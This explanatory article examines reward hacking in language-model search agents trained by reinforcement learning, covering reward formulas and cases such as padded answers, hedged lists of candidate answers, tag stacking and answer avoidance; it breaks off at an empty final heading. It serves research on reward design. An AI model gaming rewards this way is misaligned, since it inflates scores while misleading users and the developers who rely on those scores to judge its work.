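# Reward hacking in language-model search agents trained by reinforcement learning

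## How search agents are trained and what their rewards measure

A search agent is a language model that writes queries for a search engine, reads the results, and answers a question or writes a report with citations. Many developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers want correct answers supported by the search results, but the reward measures this only roughly, so a model can learn to raise the reward without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

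In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing its next output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt through the searches to the answer.

### One rollout

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the training loop that *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses as its standard example. The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer in separate pairs of tags. When the model closes a search tag, the program pauses generation, sends the query to a search engine, and adds the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the text. The model then continues writing. The rollout ends when the model gives an answer or has used its four permitted actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer,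 the program inserts a line telling it to rethink.

In one rollout that Jin and colleagues print, the agent has to find where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. The gold answer, which is the reference answer stored with the question, is "San Francisco, California". The agent searches for the single's distributor and gets back a passage about a mixtape, also called *Revenge*, which Empire Distribution released in 2017. It takes Empire Distribution to be the company, searches for its location, and finds a passage that lists its headquarters in San Francisco and other offices in New York City and Atlanta. It answers "San Francisco, California" and receives a reward of 1.

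The agent answered a question about a single using a passage about a mixtape, without noting the difference, and its answer matched the reference answer. Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, so a lucky inference receives the same reward as a careful one. The agent would also have received a reward of 1 for giving the same answer from parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights, without searching.

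### How the reward changes the policy

Search-R1 trained most of its agents with PPO, an algorithm that needs a second model to predict how much reward a rollout will earn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the second model, because it samples several rollouts for the same question and scores each against the others. Search-R1 used groups of five in its GRPO runs. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight.

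The comparison produces a number called the advantage. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the survey *Deep Research* (2025) gives it as:

advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the policy wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive query or to padding. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy near the model it started from.

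The update skips the retrieved passages because the policy did not write them. In PPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 43.1% when the update excluded retrieved text and 34.3% when it did not.

Suppose that one rollout in a group of five finds the right answer, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 2 and each of the others gets −0.5. Now suppose that all five answers are wrong, but four rollouts get 0.30 from some minor part of the reward and the fifth gets 0.32 because its layout is a little tidier. The mean is 0.304 and the standard deviation is 0.008, so the advantages are again 2 and −0.5. Because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, a 0.02 lead for layout pushes the policy as hard as a 1-point lead for a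 correct answer.

That division is a known bias of GRPO. Wan and colleagues tested a variant without it and saw no clear gain in accuracy. The variant would not remove the problem, because a rollout that scores slightly above its group's average still has a positive advantage. Training therefore still reinforces it, though less strongly, regardless of why it scored higher.

If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Wan and colleagues found that this happened with a considerable share of their questions, which were either too easy or too hard. They drew 256 rollouts per question and kept only questions that the starting policy sometimes got right, in 2.5% to 10% of attempts for the harder set and up to 50% for the easier one. When a reward has several parts and a question is too hard for the policy, every rollout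 scores zero for correctness, so the other parts alone determine the advantages.

### Four ways to compare an answer with the gold answer

The simplest rewards compare strings of words. Before comparing, the program puts both texts in lower case and strips the punctuation.

- Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer then equals the gold answer, and 0 otherwise. Where a question has several gold answers, matching any of them is enough.
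- Containment match is 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the answer. Some papers call it cover exact match.
- Token recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the answer.
- F1 combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of the answer's words that appear in the gold answer. It is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Three possible answers to the question about "Revenge" show how far these measures disagree:

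| Answer | Exact match | Containment match | Token recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empire Distribution, which Ghazi Shami founded, is based in San Francisco, California, with further offices serving New York City and Atlanta | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Los Angeles, California | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The long answer is correct, but only three of its 21 words match the gold answer, so its precision is one in seven and its F1 is 0.25. "Los Angeles, California" is wrong, but one of its three words matches, so its F1 is 0.33. With F1 as the reward, GRPO would reinforce the wrong answer over the correct one if both were in the same group. Exact match gives both a score of zero. Containment match and token recall score the correct answer higher, but they don't penalize extra words, so an agent can raise its score by listing several candidate answers.

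Containment match can also accept a short answer that is wrong. If the gold answer is "San Francisco, California", the answer "South San Francisco, California" contains it in full but names a different city. This answer scores 1 on containment match and token recall, 0.86 on F1, and 0 on exact match.

Exact match, by contrast, can reject correct answers. In another rollout from Jin and colleagues, the agent was asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, and the gold answer was "The Blue Album". The agent answered "Weezer" and received a reward of 0, even though the passage it had retrieved called the album self-titled.

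### Rewards for format, searching and citations

A format reward gives an agent credit for using the required tags and tool-call syntax. It is useful because an agent that gets its search tags wrong never reaches the search engine. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a format reward with weight λ to exact match. A right answer scored 1 in the right format and 1 − λ in the wrong format, while a wrong answer scored λ in the right format and 0 in the wrong format. They set λ at 0.2 or 0.4, depending on model size. At 0.4, a right answer in the wrong format scores only 0.2 more than a wrong answer in the right format.

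The format reward helped most with base models, which have had no training in following instructions. It raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO from 30.3% to 38.9%. The gains were small or absent for several instruction-tuned models. Accuracy fell when λ was too large, which the team attributed to overfitting to the format reward. Wan and colleagues, who started from an instruction-tuned model, found that a format reward made almost no difference.

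A process reward scores an intermediate step in the rollout, such as a search or a citation, rather than its format. The argument for process rewards is that a single score at the end of a long search gives the policy little to learn from, since it does not show which steps helped. But each added step reward also gives the policy another way to earn reward without finding the answer. The same study by Jin and colleagues tested a process reward for retrieval, in which a rollout with a wrong answer earned a further 0.1 if the gold answer appeared in the passages it had retrieved. The extra reward brought no consistent improvement, and raising its weight made accuracy worse.

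String comparisons can't grade a free-form answer or a long report, so developers use a judge model, a second language model that grades the agent's output to produce the reward. In the simplest setup, the judge receives the question, the gold answer and the agent's answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It can accept "Weezer" for "The Blue Album" if it identifies them as names for the same record.

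A report on an open question has no gold answer, so the judge scores it against a rubric, a list of written criteria. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge gives the report a score from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The program rescales these scores to between 0 and 1, and the rubric reward is their average, weighted by importance. For example, if a report gets full marks on a criterion with weight 3 and half marks on the only other criterion, with weight 1, its rubric reward is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.875.

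A citation reward scores the sources that the agent attaches to its claims. A weak design can count citations or check whether they are well formed, while a stricter one uses a judge model to check whether the cited text supports the claim. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses the stricter kind. A model breaks each training question into single-fact statements, and a judge checks whether the material the agent cited fully supports each statement the agent worked out.

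### From exact match to composite rewards

The first systems of 2025 used simple rewards. Search-R1, from March, rewarded only exact match. Its designers left out a format reward because their model already kept to the format, and they avoided learned reward models partly because of the cost. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, trained a search agent with GRPO and without worked examples of reasoning. Even with its simple reward, the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 averaged 43.1% accuracy over seven question-answering datasets, against 30.4% for the same model with a single round of retrieval and no reinforcement learning.

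F1 soon overtook exact match. It gives partial credit, so fewer groups of rollouts tie at zero. Wan and colleagues name seven earlier projects that trained on F1, including the agents R1-Searcher and StepSearch. By February 2026, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described reliance on F1 as close to standard. *SearchGym* (2026) still trains on F1 and uses a judge model only to evaluate the finished agent. This separation is useful because the agent is then evaluated on a different measure from the one it was trained to raise.

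Others have moved the judge into training itself. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with verdicts from a small, cheap judge model and got a substantially more accurate agent. For long reports there is little alternative, and the rewards of 2026 often add several scores together. The total in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which follows a recipe from 2025, is:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

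A report that met none of the rubric's criteria could in principle still receive 0.5 from the other terms, the same reward as a report that met every criterion but scored zero on those terms. *ARBOR* (2026) also uses rubrics in the process reward, where a judge compares two rollouts on one criterion at a time and records a win, a tie or a loss.

In October 2025, Lin and colleagues had already noted this shift from rewards with a single aim to rewards that combine correctness with efficiency, faithfulness and other goals. They listed reward hacking among the problems it leaves unsolved.

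### Telling reward hacking from error and collapse

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives much the same definition and credits it to Krakovna and colleagues (2020) and Skalse and colleagues (2022). The definition does not require any intent on the model's part, because it concerns only how the score relates to the goal when training optimizes the score.

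An ordinary error is not reward hacking. A Search-R1 agent was asked who directed a certain film with the actor Steve Cochran. It ran several fruitless searches and answered Sam Peckinpah, but the gold answer was Louis King. The agent correctly received a reward of 0, so the reward did not reinforce the mistake. The "Weezer" answer reflects a fault in the reward, but it is not hacking either, because the agent gained nothing from the fault.

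Training collapse is different again because the reward itself falls, so a developer who watches the reward curve will notice it at once. Jin and colleagues saw collapse in GRPO runs that went on for many steps, while their PPO runs stayed stable. *CodeScout* (2026), which trains agents to find the relevant parts of a code base, reports a run whose reward sank to near zero because the agent kept using up its allotted steps without submitting an answer.

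Reward hacking is hard to notice because the reward curve looks healthy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about chatbots trained on human preferences, citing experiments by Gao and colleagues in which quality began to fall while the reward kept rising. The decline showed up only in a separate evaluation, not in the usual training charts of the reward and the policy's distance from its starting point. The first kind of evidence for hacking is therefore a reward that rises or stays high while a measure not used in training stalls or falls.

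*What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a gap of this kind in a search agent. The reward, which gave separate points for searching, for citations that looked grounded and for format, stayed at about 0.50 while exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum rollout length did not fix the problem, which suggests that the agent wasn't just running out of room. However, this is one training run, and the independent measure, exact match, has the limitations shown by the Weezer question. If an agent's answers become wordier, exact match will fall even where the answers remain correct.

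A gap between curves also does not show whether training caused the bad behaviour or the model had it from the start. To test this, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, compares each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. In several settings, an independent grader rejected the trained model's answers more often in cases where its reward had risen than across all cases, so the gains came disproportionately from bad answers. A weakness that the model had all along would not produce that pattern.

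The second kind of evidence comes from finding the behaviour in the rollouts. It is most convincing when it is also clear how the behaviour earns the reward. Xu and colleagues reran Search-R1 with exact match as the reward and saw the number of reasoning tags rise sharply before training collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with roughly zero in stable training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to stack tags for reward. But exact match does not reward tags, so the correlation may reflect faulty credit assignment or some third factor, and the case for hacking is weaker than it would be if the reward counted tags.

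Changing the reward and training again is a better test. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) first trained a medical search agent on the sum of a correctness score and a small format score. The format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated with no clear trend. The developers then gave the format score only when the answer was correct, and both scores rose together.

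## Listing several candidate answers: MaskSearch, ZeroSearch and A²Search

Containment match and token recall ignore extra words, so an agent unsure between two or three answers can list them all and earn the full reward if any is right, even though the reader can't tell which one to believe. Developers found this exploit in some of the earliest search agents of 2025 and tried to prevent it with length penalties, F1 and judge models. A²Search instead lets its agent give several answers, because many questions have more than one valid answer, and uses a reward designed to keep the lists short.

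### When a second answer pays

Suppose an agent has finished searching and has three candidate answers, whose probabilities of being the gold answer are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The candidates are equally long and share no words.

If the agent lists *k* candidates and one of them is right, every word of the gold answer appears in the list, so recall is 1. Only one word in *k* belongs to the gold answer, so precision is 1/*k*. This gives:

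F1 = 2 × (1/*k*) × 1 / (1/*k* + 1) = 2/(*k* + 1)

A right answer earns 1 on its own, 0.67 in a list of two and 0.5 in a list of three. The expected reward is this figure multiplied by the chance that the list contains the gold answer:

| Reward | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment match, token recall, or a judge that accepts any match | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
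| F1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Exact match, or a judge that rejects lists | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Under containment match, each new candidate adds its own chance of being right, so a longer list never lowers the expected score. Under exact match, only a single answer can score. F1 lies between them, and in the example it is highest for a list of two. A second answer raises expected F1 when (*p*₁ + *p*₂) × 2/3 is greater than *p*₁, so it must be more than half as likely as the first. In general, if *k* candidates have a combined chance *S*, adding another raises expected F1 only if its own chance is above *S*/(*k* + 1). The third candidate in the example has a chance of 0.1, below the required 0.23.

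F1 therefore discourages lists mainly when the agent considers one candidate much more likely than the others. On the questions where the agent knows least, the longest list still has the highest expected score. For example, if ten candidates each have a 0.1 chance of being correct, the expected F1 is 0.10 for a single answer and 0.18 for a list of all ten.

The wording of the list also affects the reward. Putting the word "or" between two candidates lowers F1, while a comma does not. Two two-word names joined by "or" make five words, of which two can match, so F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.57. The expected reward for that list is 0.40, the same as the agent would get by naming only its favourite.

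The policy doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic, because training favours whichever kind of answer earns more on average.

### Token recall with and without a length penalty

In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison of rewards for this problem. Their agents first learned to fill gaps in Wikipedia passages using a search tool, and then to answer questions that require combining several facts. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. Half of the reward was for format and half for the answer. The team tried scoring the answer by token recall, by token recall with a length penalty, and by the verdict of a judge model.

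With plain token recall as the reward, the 7-billion-parameter agent padded its answers with a lot of irrelevant text, and their length rose sharply. Unlike listing, padding doesn't require any candidate answers, because a long enough passage on the right subject will probably contain the words of the gold answer.

The length penalty was meant to stop this. With the settings that Wu and colleagues chose, it works as follows:

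answer reward = token recall − 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × gold length))

The logarithm counts as 0 when it is negative and as 4 when it is greater than 4. An answer can therefore be eight times as long as the gold answer without penalty. Each further doubling lowers the score by 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the gold answer is "San Francisco, California", the agent can use 24 words without penalty, enough to list eight three-word places. A list of sixteen would lose 0.2. Even an answer of unlimited length would score 0.2 if it contained the gold answer, while a short wrong answer with no matching words scores 0.

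The penalty made the answers much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the agent now listed several candidates within the limit. A list of up to eight equally long candidates incurs no penalty, so its expected reward is the same as under plain token recall, which gave 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80 in the example above. The agent therefore no longer had a reason to pad its answers, but it could still increase its expected reward by listing more candidates. Wu and colleagues describe this behaviour in one sentence and give no examples, so it is unclear how long the lists were.

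A stricter penalty would not have solved the problem cleanly. If only the length of the gold answer were free of penalty, a second candidate would double the length and lower the reward by 0.2, whether or not the list was right. Adding it would still raise the expected reward whenever its own chance of being correct was above 0.2, so the candidate with a 0.3 chance would still be worth adding. The penalty would also fall on correct answers written as full sentences, because length doesn't distinguish an explanation from a list of guesses. The 21-word answer about Empire Distribution's offices is seven times as long as its gold answer and would lose 0.56.

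F1 also penalizes length, but from the first extra word and in proportion to the score. A right answer padded to eight times the gold length has an F1 of 0.22, while the MaskSearch formula still gives it 1.

The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, returned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Training on its verdicts beat training on plain token recall by 34.71 points and on token recall with a length penalty by 19.48. These are most likely percentage points of judged accuracy, the share of development-set answers that a Qwen 72B model accepted as correct. Wu and colleagues don't name the measure next to the figures, but they discuss them in terms of evaluation by a model, and token recall would be a poor measure because the padding agent had learned to inflate it. If so, the length penalty closed about 15 points of the 35-point gap between token recall and the judge reward.

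The size of the gap should be treated with some caution, because the winning agent was trained on verdicts from what appears to be the same model that evaluated it. Any habit that made this model more likely to accept answers, without improving them, would have raised both the training reward and the evaluation score. The comparison is still good evidence against token recall, since the padding and the drop in judged accuracy appeared together and both changed when the reward did. Wu and colleagues still report their main benchmark results as token recall. Their final reinforcement-learning agents were trained on the judge's verdicts and had no incentive to pad, but the measure remains easy to inflate.

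### Exact match or containment match

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, trained search agents without a search engine. A second language model wrote the documents that a search might have returned, which saved the fees for tens of thousands of real searches. In preliminary runs with a reward they call exact match, the policy tended to write very long answers to raise its chance of including the correct one. They describe this as reward hacking and say they replaced the reward with F1 to reduce it.

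The description doesn't fit exact match in its usual sense, under which long answers would have earned nothing and training would have made them rarer. The early reward was probably a containment match, which would explain the long answers. This is an inference, because ZeroSearch defines exact match strictly for evaluating the finished agents but doesn't define the test behind the early reward. The paper also gives no figures or examples from those runs, so the case is weakly documented, and it doesn't show that strict exact match leads to long answers.

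A comparison by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, supports that reading. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with exact match, containment match and F1 as the answer reward. Exact match produced the shortest responses in training. With containment match, the agent often wrote lengthy responses that included the correct answer among extraneous information. The table gives the average scores of the finished agents on three datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle:

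| Reward used in training | Scored by exact match | Scored by containment match | Scored by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.3 | 39.7 | 44.2 |
| Containment match | 50.5 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| F1 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 |

The agent trained on F1 led on all three averages, even on the measure the containment-match agent was trained on. But its lead on that measure was only 1.1 points, and the containment-match agent did better on Bamboogle.

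The table also gives a rough idea of how often answers contained surplus text. An answer that passes containment match but fails exact match has something added to the gold answer. That was true of 9.0% of answers from the agent trained on containment match and 7.6% from the agent trained on F1. The difference is small, so the finished containment-match agent can't have been listing candidates on most questions. One reason may be the format rule, which allowed only a short final answer between the answer tags and deducted 2 points for a breach. Song and colleagues had tightened their format rules step by step in response to reward hacking. They describe padding under containment match but don't mention lists of candidates.

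Exact match gives no credit for a list of answers, but its agent still did badly, for a different reason. On HotpotQA it was close to the other two, scoring 62.0 on containment match against their 65.0 and 65.4. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored only 29.0, against 59.2 and 63.6. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. But the rewards also differed in scale. Exact match and containment match were worth +1 or −1, while F1 ran from 0 to 1, so the 2-point format penalty was twice the range of the F1 reward but only equal to the range of the other two. Search-R1 trained well on exact match, so the poor result may be partly due to this set-up.

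The clearest evidence that containment match leads to listing comes from models that don't search. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open medical questions. The model had to put its final answer in a box, and it earned the reward if the gold answer appeared anywhere inside. It learned to put several answers in the box. A judge model instructed to penalize such answers accepted 25.2% of its responses, down from 43.2% before training.

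Another copy of the model was trained on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the reward required choosing the correct option. It scored 46.3% on the open questions, so medical training as such did not cause the fall. Part of the fall occurred because the judge penalized lists, not because the model had lost knowledge. The policy had stopped committing to one answer because the reward didn't require it. This habit also spread to prompts that asked for a list, where the model often packed several answers into a single item, and judged accuracy in that format fell from 40.0% to 3.6%.

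The evidence here is better than for ZeroSearch because the reward has an exact definition, the behaviour is visible in the outputs, and there are two comparison models.

### What the judge's instructions allow

Whether a judge model prevents listing several answers depends on how it is instructed to treat the extra candidates. If it accepts any response that contains the gold answer, it works like containment match, except that it tolerates more variation in wording.

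Under the MaskSearch reward prompt, a response that lists multiple answers is incorrect. In the prompt's example, the question is about the names of Barack Obama's children, and the response lists Malia, Sasha, Susan, Natasha Marian and Einstein. This is marked incorrect even though it includes both right names. The prompt does accept a response which says that most people would name Malia and Sasha but that the writer is unsure and needs to check. An agent can thus admit doubt without losing the reward, provided that it doesn't add wrong names.

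Other judge prompts are less specific. In the same project, the prompt for selecting training examples asks only whether the response is correct, given the correct answer. The R1-Searcher evaluation prompt asks whether the prediction fully agrees with the gold answer in meaning and key information. A judge could reasonably accept or reject a list of three names under either wording. Wu and colleagues did not train an agent with a judge that lacked the rule against lists, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from the rule and how much from using a judge.

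Taveekitworachai and colleagues did change the judge's instructions, in an experiment on ranked lists. Their judge looked for the first item in the list that matched the gold answer, and the reward was 1 divided by that item's position, so a match in third place earned 0.33. When they simplified the judge's prompt, the policy began to produce vague or grouped answers. Such an item is another form of listing, because it can cover several diagnoses at once and still take first place. The training reward went up, but the model scored 26.2% in the final evaluation, compared with 48.7% for the model trained with the full prompt.

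That reward also failed to discourage long lists. Extra items after a match don't lower the score, and if a list has no match yet, another item can only help. Four of the models trained on position-based or simple list rewards ended up writing lists that averaged more than 700 items. Taveekitworachai and colleagues think that repetition at the end of the lists and a lower tendency to stop writing may explain much of this, so the full length shouldn't be counted as a deliberate attempt to cover more answers.

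There is little published evidence of search agents giving a judge model several candidate answers. The reward in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, shows where the risk would lie. A judge compares the search agent's final answer with the reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit when the reference is a list or a description. To be eligible for a reward, the agent must commit to an explicit final answer, and a positive reward requires at least two successful tool calls.

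Partial credit suits a question such as "Who were the original members of the Beatles?", because an agent that finds two of the four has done some of the work. But if the judge gives 0.5 for two right names and deducts nothing for wrong ones, the agent can add guesses without lowering its score. The judge would have to subtract something for wrong names to discourage this. The MaskSearch judge avoids the problem by giving no partial credit, so an answer with only two of the four names counts as incorrect. As a result, the policy gets no signal from a half-finished answer.

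### Questions with several valid answers

Rules against lists assume that each question has one right answer. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption on the datasets that most search agents train on. One example asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for more than one label. The gold answer is Warner Music Group, which owns Warner Bros. Records, but Sony Music Entertainment, which owns Columbia Records, is equally correct. With exact match as the reward, an agent that searched carefully and answered "Sony Music Entertainment" would receive 0.

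To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues had five existing search agents attempt 49,938 questions 16 times each, which produced about 4 million rollouts. They kept answers that differed from the gold answer if the agent had also found the gold answer in another attempt. Four commercial language models then checked whether the search results in each rollout supported its answer, and at least three had to agree. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 accepted answers and agreed with 96. Finally, a model grouped different wordings of the same answer.

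This procedure found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions. The share was 27.6% for MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need several steps, 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of the alternatives differ only in their level of detail. For example, one question asks where an Ottoman sultan died, and the two accepted answers are Constantinople and Çırağan Palace, which is in that city. Even so, a reward tied to one gold answer would penalize an agent for choosing the other.

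The A²Search agent can therefore return several answers, and its prompt allows up to three. The reward uses F1 computed over whole answers instead of words. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that match a reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answers that the agent found. Matching is exact, but known variants of a name count. Two spellings of one answer count as a single hit, so an agent that gives both has a precision of only 50%. The full reward is:

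- 0 if the format is invalid, which includes rollouts without a successful search
- 0.1 if the format is valid but no answer matches
- 1 − α × (1 − answer-level F1) if at least one answer matches

The parameter α sets how much reward an imperfect list loses. A list with at least one match earns at least 0.8 when α = 0.2 and at least 0.2 when α = 0.8, however many wrong answers it contains. The table shows the reward for a question with one reference answer when the agent's list includes that answer. The fifth column, calculated from the formula, shows how likely a second answer must be to be correct, relative to the first, before adding it raises the expected reward. The last column shows how the 7-billion-parameter agent behaved in training.

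| α | List of two | List of three | List of ten | Second answer pays above | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 8% | Number of answers rose rapidly |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 17% | Moderate number of answers |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 42% | Nearly always one answer |

This ablation is strong evidence that the reward controls how many answers the agent lists, since only α changed between the runs. The effect is also in the direction expected from the reward formula. At α = 0.2, almost any second guess is worth adding, and the agent learned to list many answers so that at least one would match. At α = 0.8, a second answer is worth adding only if it is a strong alternative to the first.

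The arithmetic only partly explains why the trained agent settled on one answer almost everywhere. Even at α = 0.8, an agent with two candidates that have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 of being correct would do better to list both. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of the training questions have only one valid answer. Perhaps a general habit of giving one answer was easier to learn than judging each question separately.

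α also affects the incentive to find further valid answers. If a question has two reference answers and the agent gives only one of them, its answer-level F1 is 0.67. It then loses 0.07 at α = 0.2 and 0.27 at α = 0.8. A low value therefore does little to reward complete answers. It encourages long lists because they are more likely to contain at least one match. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4 for their final agents.

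### Ambiguity or hedging

Whether a list counts as reward hacking depends on what the reward was meant to measure. "Warner Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment" is a complete answer if the agent has found Crowell's recordings for both companies, but a hedge if it has failed to find out which company is right. Answer-level F1 gives the same score in both cases. The A²Search agent also writes a short rationale with its evidence, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence supports each answer.

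One way to look for hedging is to compare how often the agent gives several answers with how often the questions have several. Zhang and colleagues estimated the second figure for their test sets with the same checks that they had used on the training questions. The comparison for the 7-billion-parameter agent looks like this:

| Test set | Questions with a known alternative answer | Questions on which the agent gave several answers |
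|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| PopQA | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| Natural Questions | 12.7% | 25.8% |
| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Bamboogle | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 15.4% |

As Zhang and colleagues note, the agent lists several answers more often on the more ambiguous test sets, so it has learned something about ambiguity. But it gives several answers to roughly twice as many questions as have a known alternative answer. The estimates of how many questions have alternatives are probably too low, since they include only alternatives that one of five older agents found in six attempts, but only a large undercount would account for the difference on MuSiQue. Some of the lists are probably hedges, which the reward encourages. At α = 0.4, adding a second guess raises the expected reward even if the question has a single right answer and the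 second guess is only a fifth as likely to be right as the first.

A few of the lists are also very long. On MuSiQue, the agent gave more than three answers to 6.9% of the questions, despite the limit in its prompt. It averaged 2.26 answers over the whole set, so these long lists must have contained about eleven answers each. The 3-billion-parameter version almost always kept to the limit and averaged 1.40 answers.

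The benchmark results don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Zhang and colleagues trained a comparison agent on the same questions with only the original gold answers, and it gave one answer each time. On four multi-step datasets, the 7-billion-parameter A²Search agent averaged an answer-level F1 of 48.4%, against 44.4% for the comparison agent. When a judge model decided which answers matched, the scores were 62.7% and 57.5%, so the advantage did not come from trying several spellings of one name. But hedging can also raise answer-level F1. For a question with one gold answer, a set of *k* guesses that includes it again scores 2/(*k* + 1), so adding a second guess raises the expected score if it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first.

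The fairest test in the A²Search paper is AmbigQA, where human annotators supplied the alternative answers, an average of 2.1 per question. A²Search scored 48.1%, against 44.6% for the comparison agent and 47.5% for an agent trained on AmbigQA itself. A²Search averaged 1.45 answers per question, fewer than the annotators, so excessive listing probably doesn't explain its lead on this set.

Lists can also be useful for expressing an agent's uncertainty. Taveekitworachai and colleagues argue that doctors work with a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and that a single confident answer can lead them to adopt a wrong one. They tested their best ranking model on 1,149 medical questions for which experts had supplied all valid answers. In 43 cases, the model's list contained a valid answer that the original single-answer test had marked as wrong.

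A ranked list shows that the question is unsettled and which answer the model ranks first, whereas a string of names in a field meant for one answer shows neither. The ranking doesn't show how much more likely the first answer is than the second, a limitation that Taveekitworachai and colleagues acknowledge.

Another training run would help to settle the question for A²Search. It would use the same prompt and the same α, but only the original gold answer for each question. The agent would get no reward for finding alternatives, so any lists it learned to write would be hedges. The comparison agent doesn't provide this test because its prompt specified a single answer.

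## Withholding the answer: a rerun of Search-R1 with an F1 reward

An agent can also fail by giving no answer. When Xu and colleagues reran Search-R1 with F1 as the reward, the agent left more and more questions unanswered, and its score fell. They call this answer avoidance and attribute it to the reward being zero for both missing and wrong answers. Small penalties for skipping the search or the answer stabilized training. However, the reward fell during the collapse, so it is doubtful that this was reward hacking.

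### The collapse under F1

Xu and colleagues kept Search-R1's retriever, 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with PPO for 600 steps of 512 rollouts each, using either exact match or F1 as the reward. They prompted the agent to search or answer directly, without writing out its reasoning first.

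The F1 run was stable for the first 250 steps, although its answers were about 18% longer than the exact-match run's, as expected given that F1 penalizes extra words less. Later the score dropped sharply. The share of questions the agent answered dropped at the same time, while its accuracy on those questions stayed about the same. The smaller model showed the same pattern.

Overall accuracy is the share of questions the agent answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. For example, an agent that gets 45% of its answers right has an overall accuracy of 45% if it answers every question, but 18% if it answers 40% of them.

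The table gives the average scores on seven test sets, in percent. The last row is the repaired reward, which adds the penalties.

| Reward used in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Agents trained on plain F1 did worse than those trained on exact match, even when F1 was the test measure, though the difference was under one point for the 3-billion-parameter model. The F1-trained agents scored 39.1% and 28.8%, far higher than an agent that had mostly stopped answering would score, so their scores probably come from checkpoints saved before the worst of the collapse or after a recovery. The evidence for answer avoidance is in the training curves rather than the final scores.

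### Does the tie at zero explain it?

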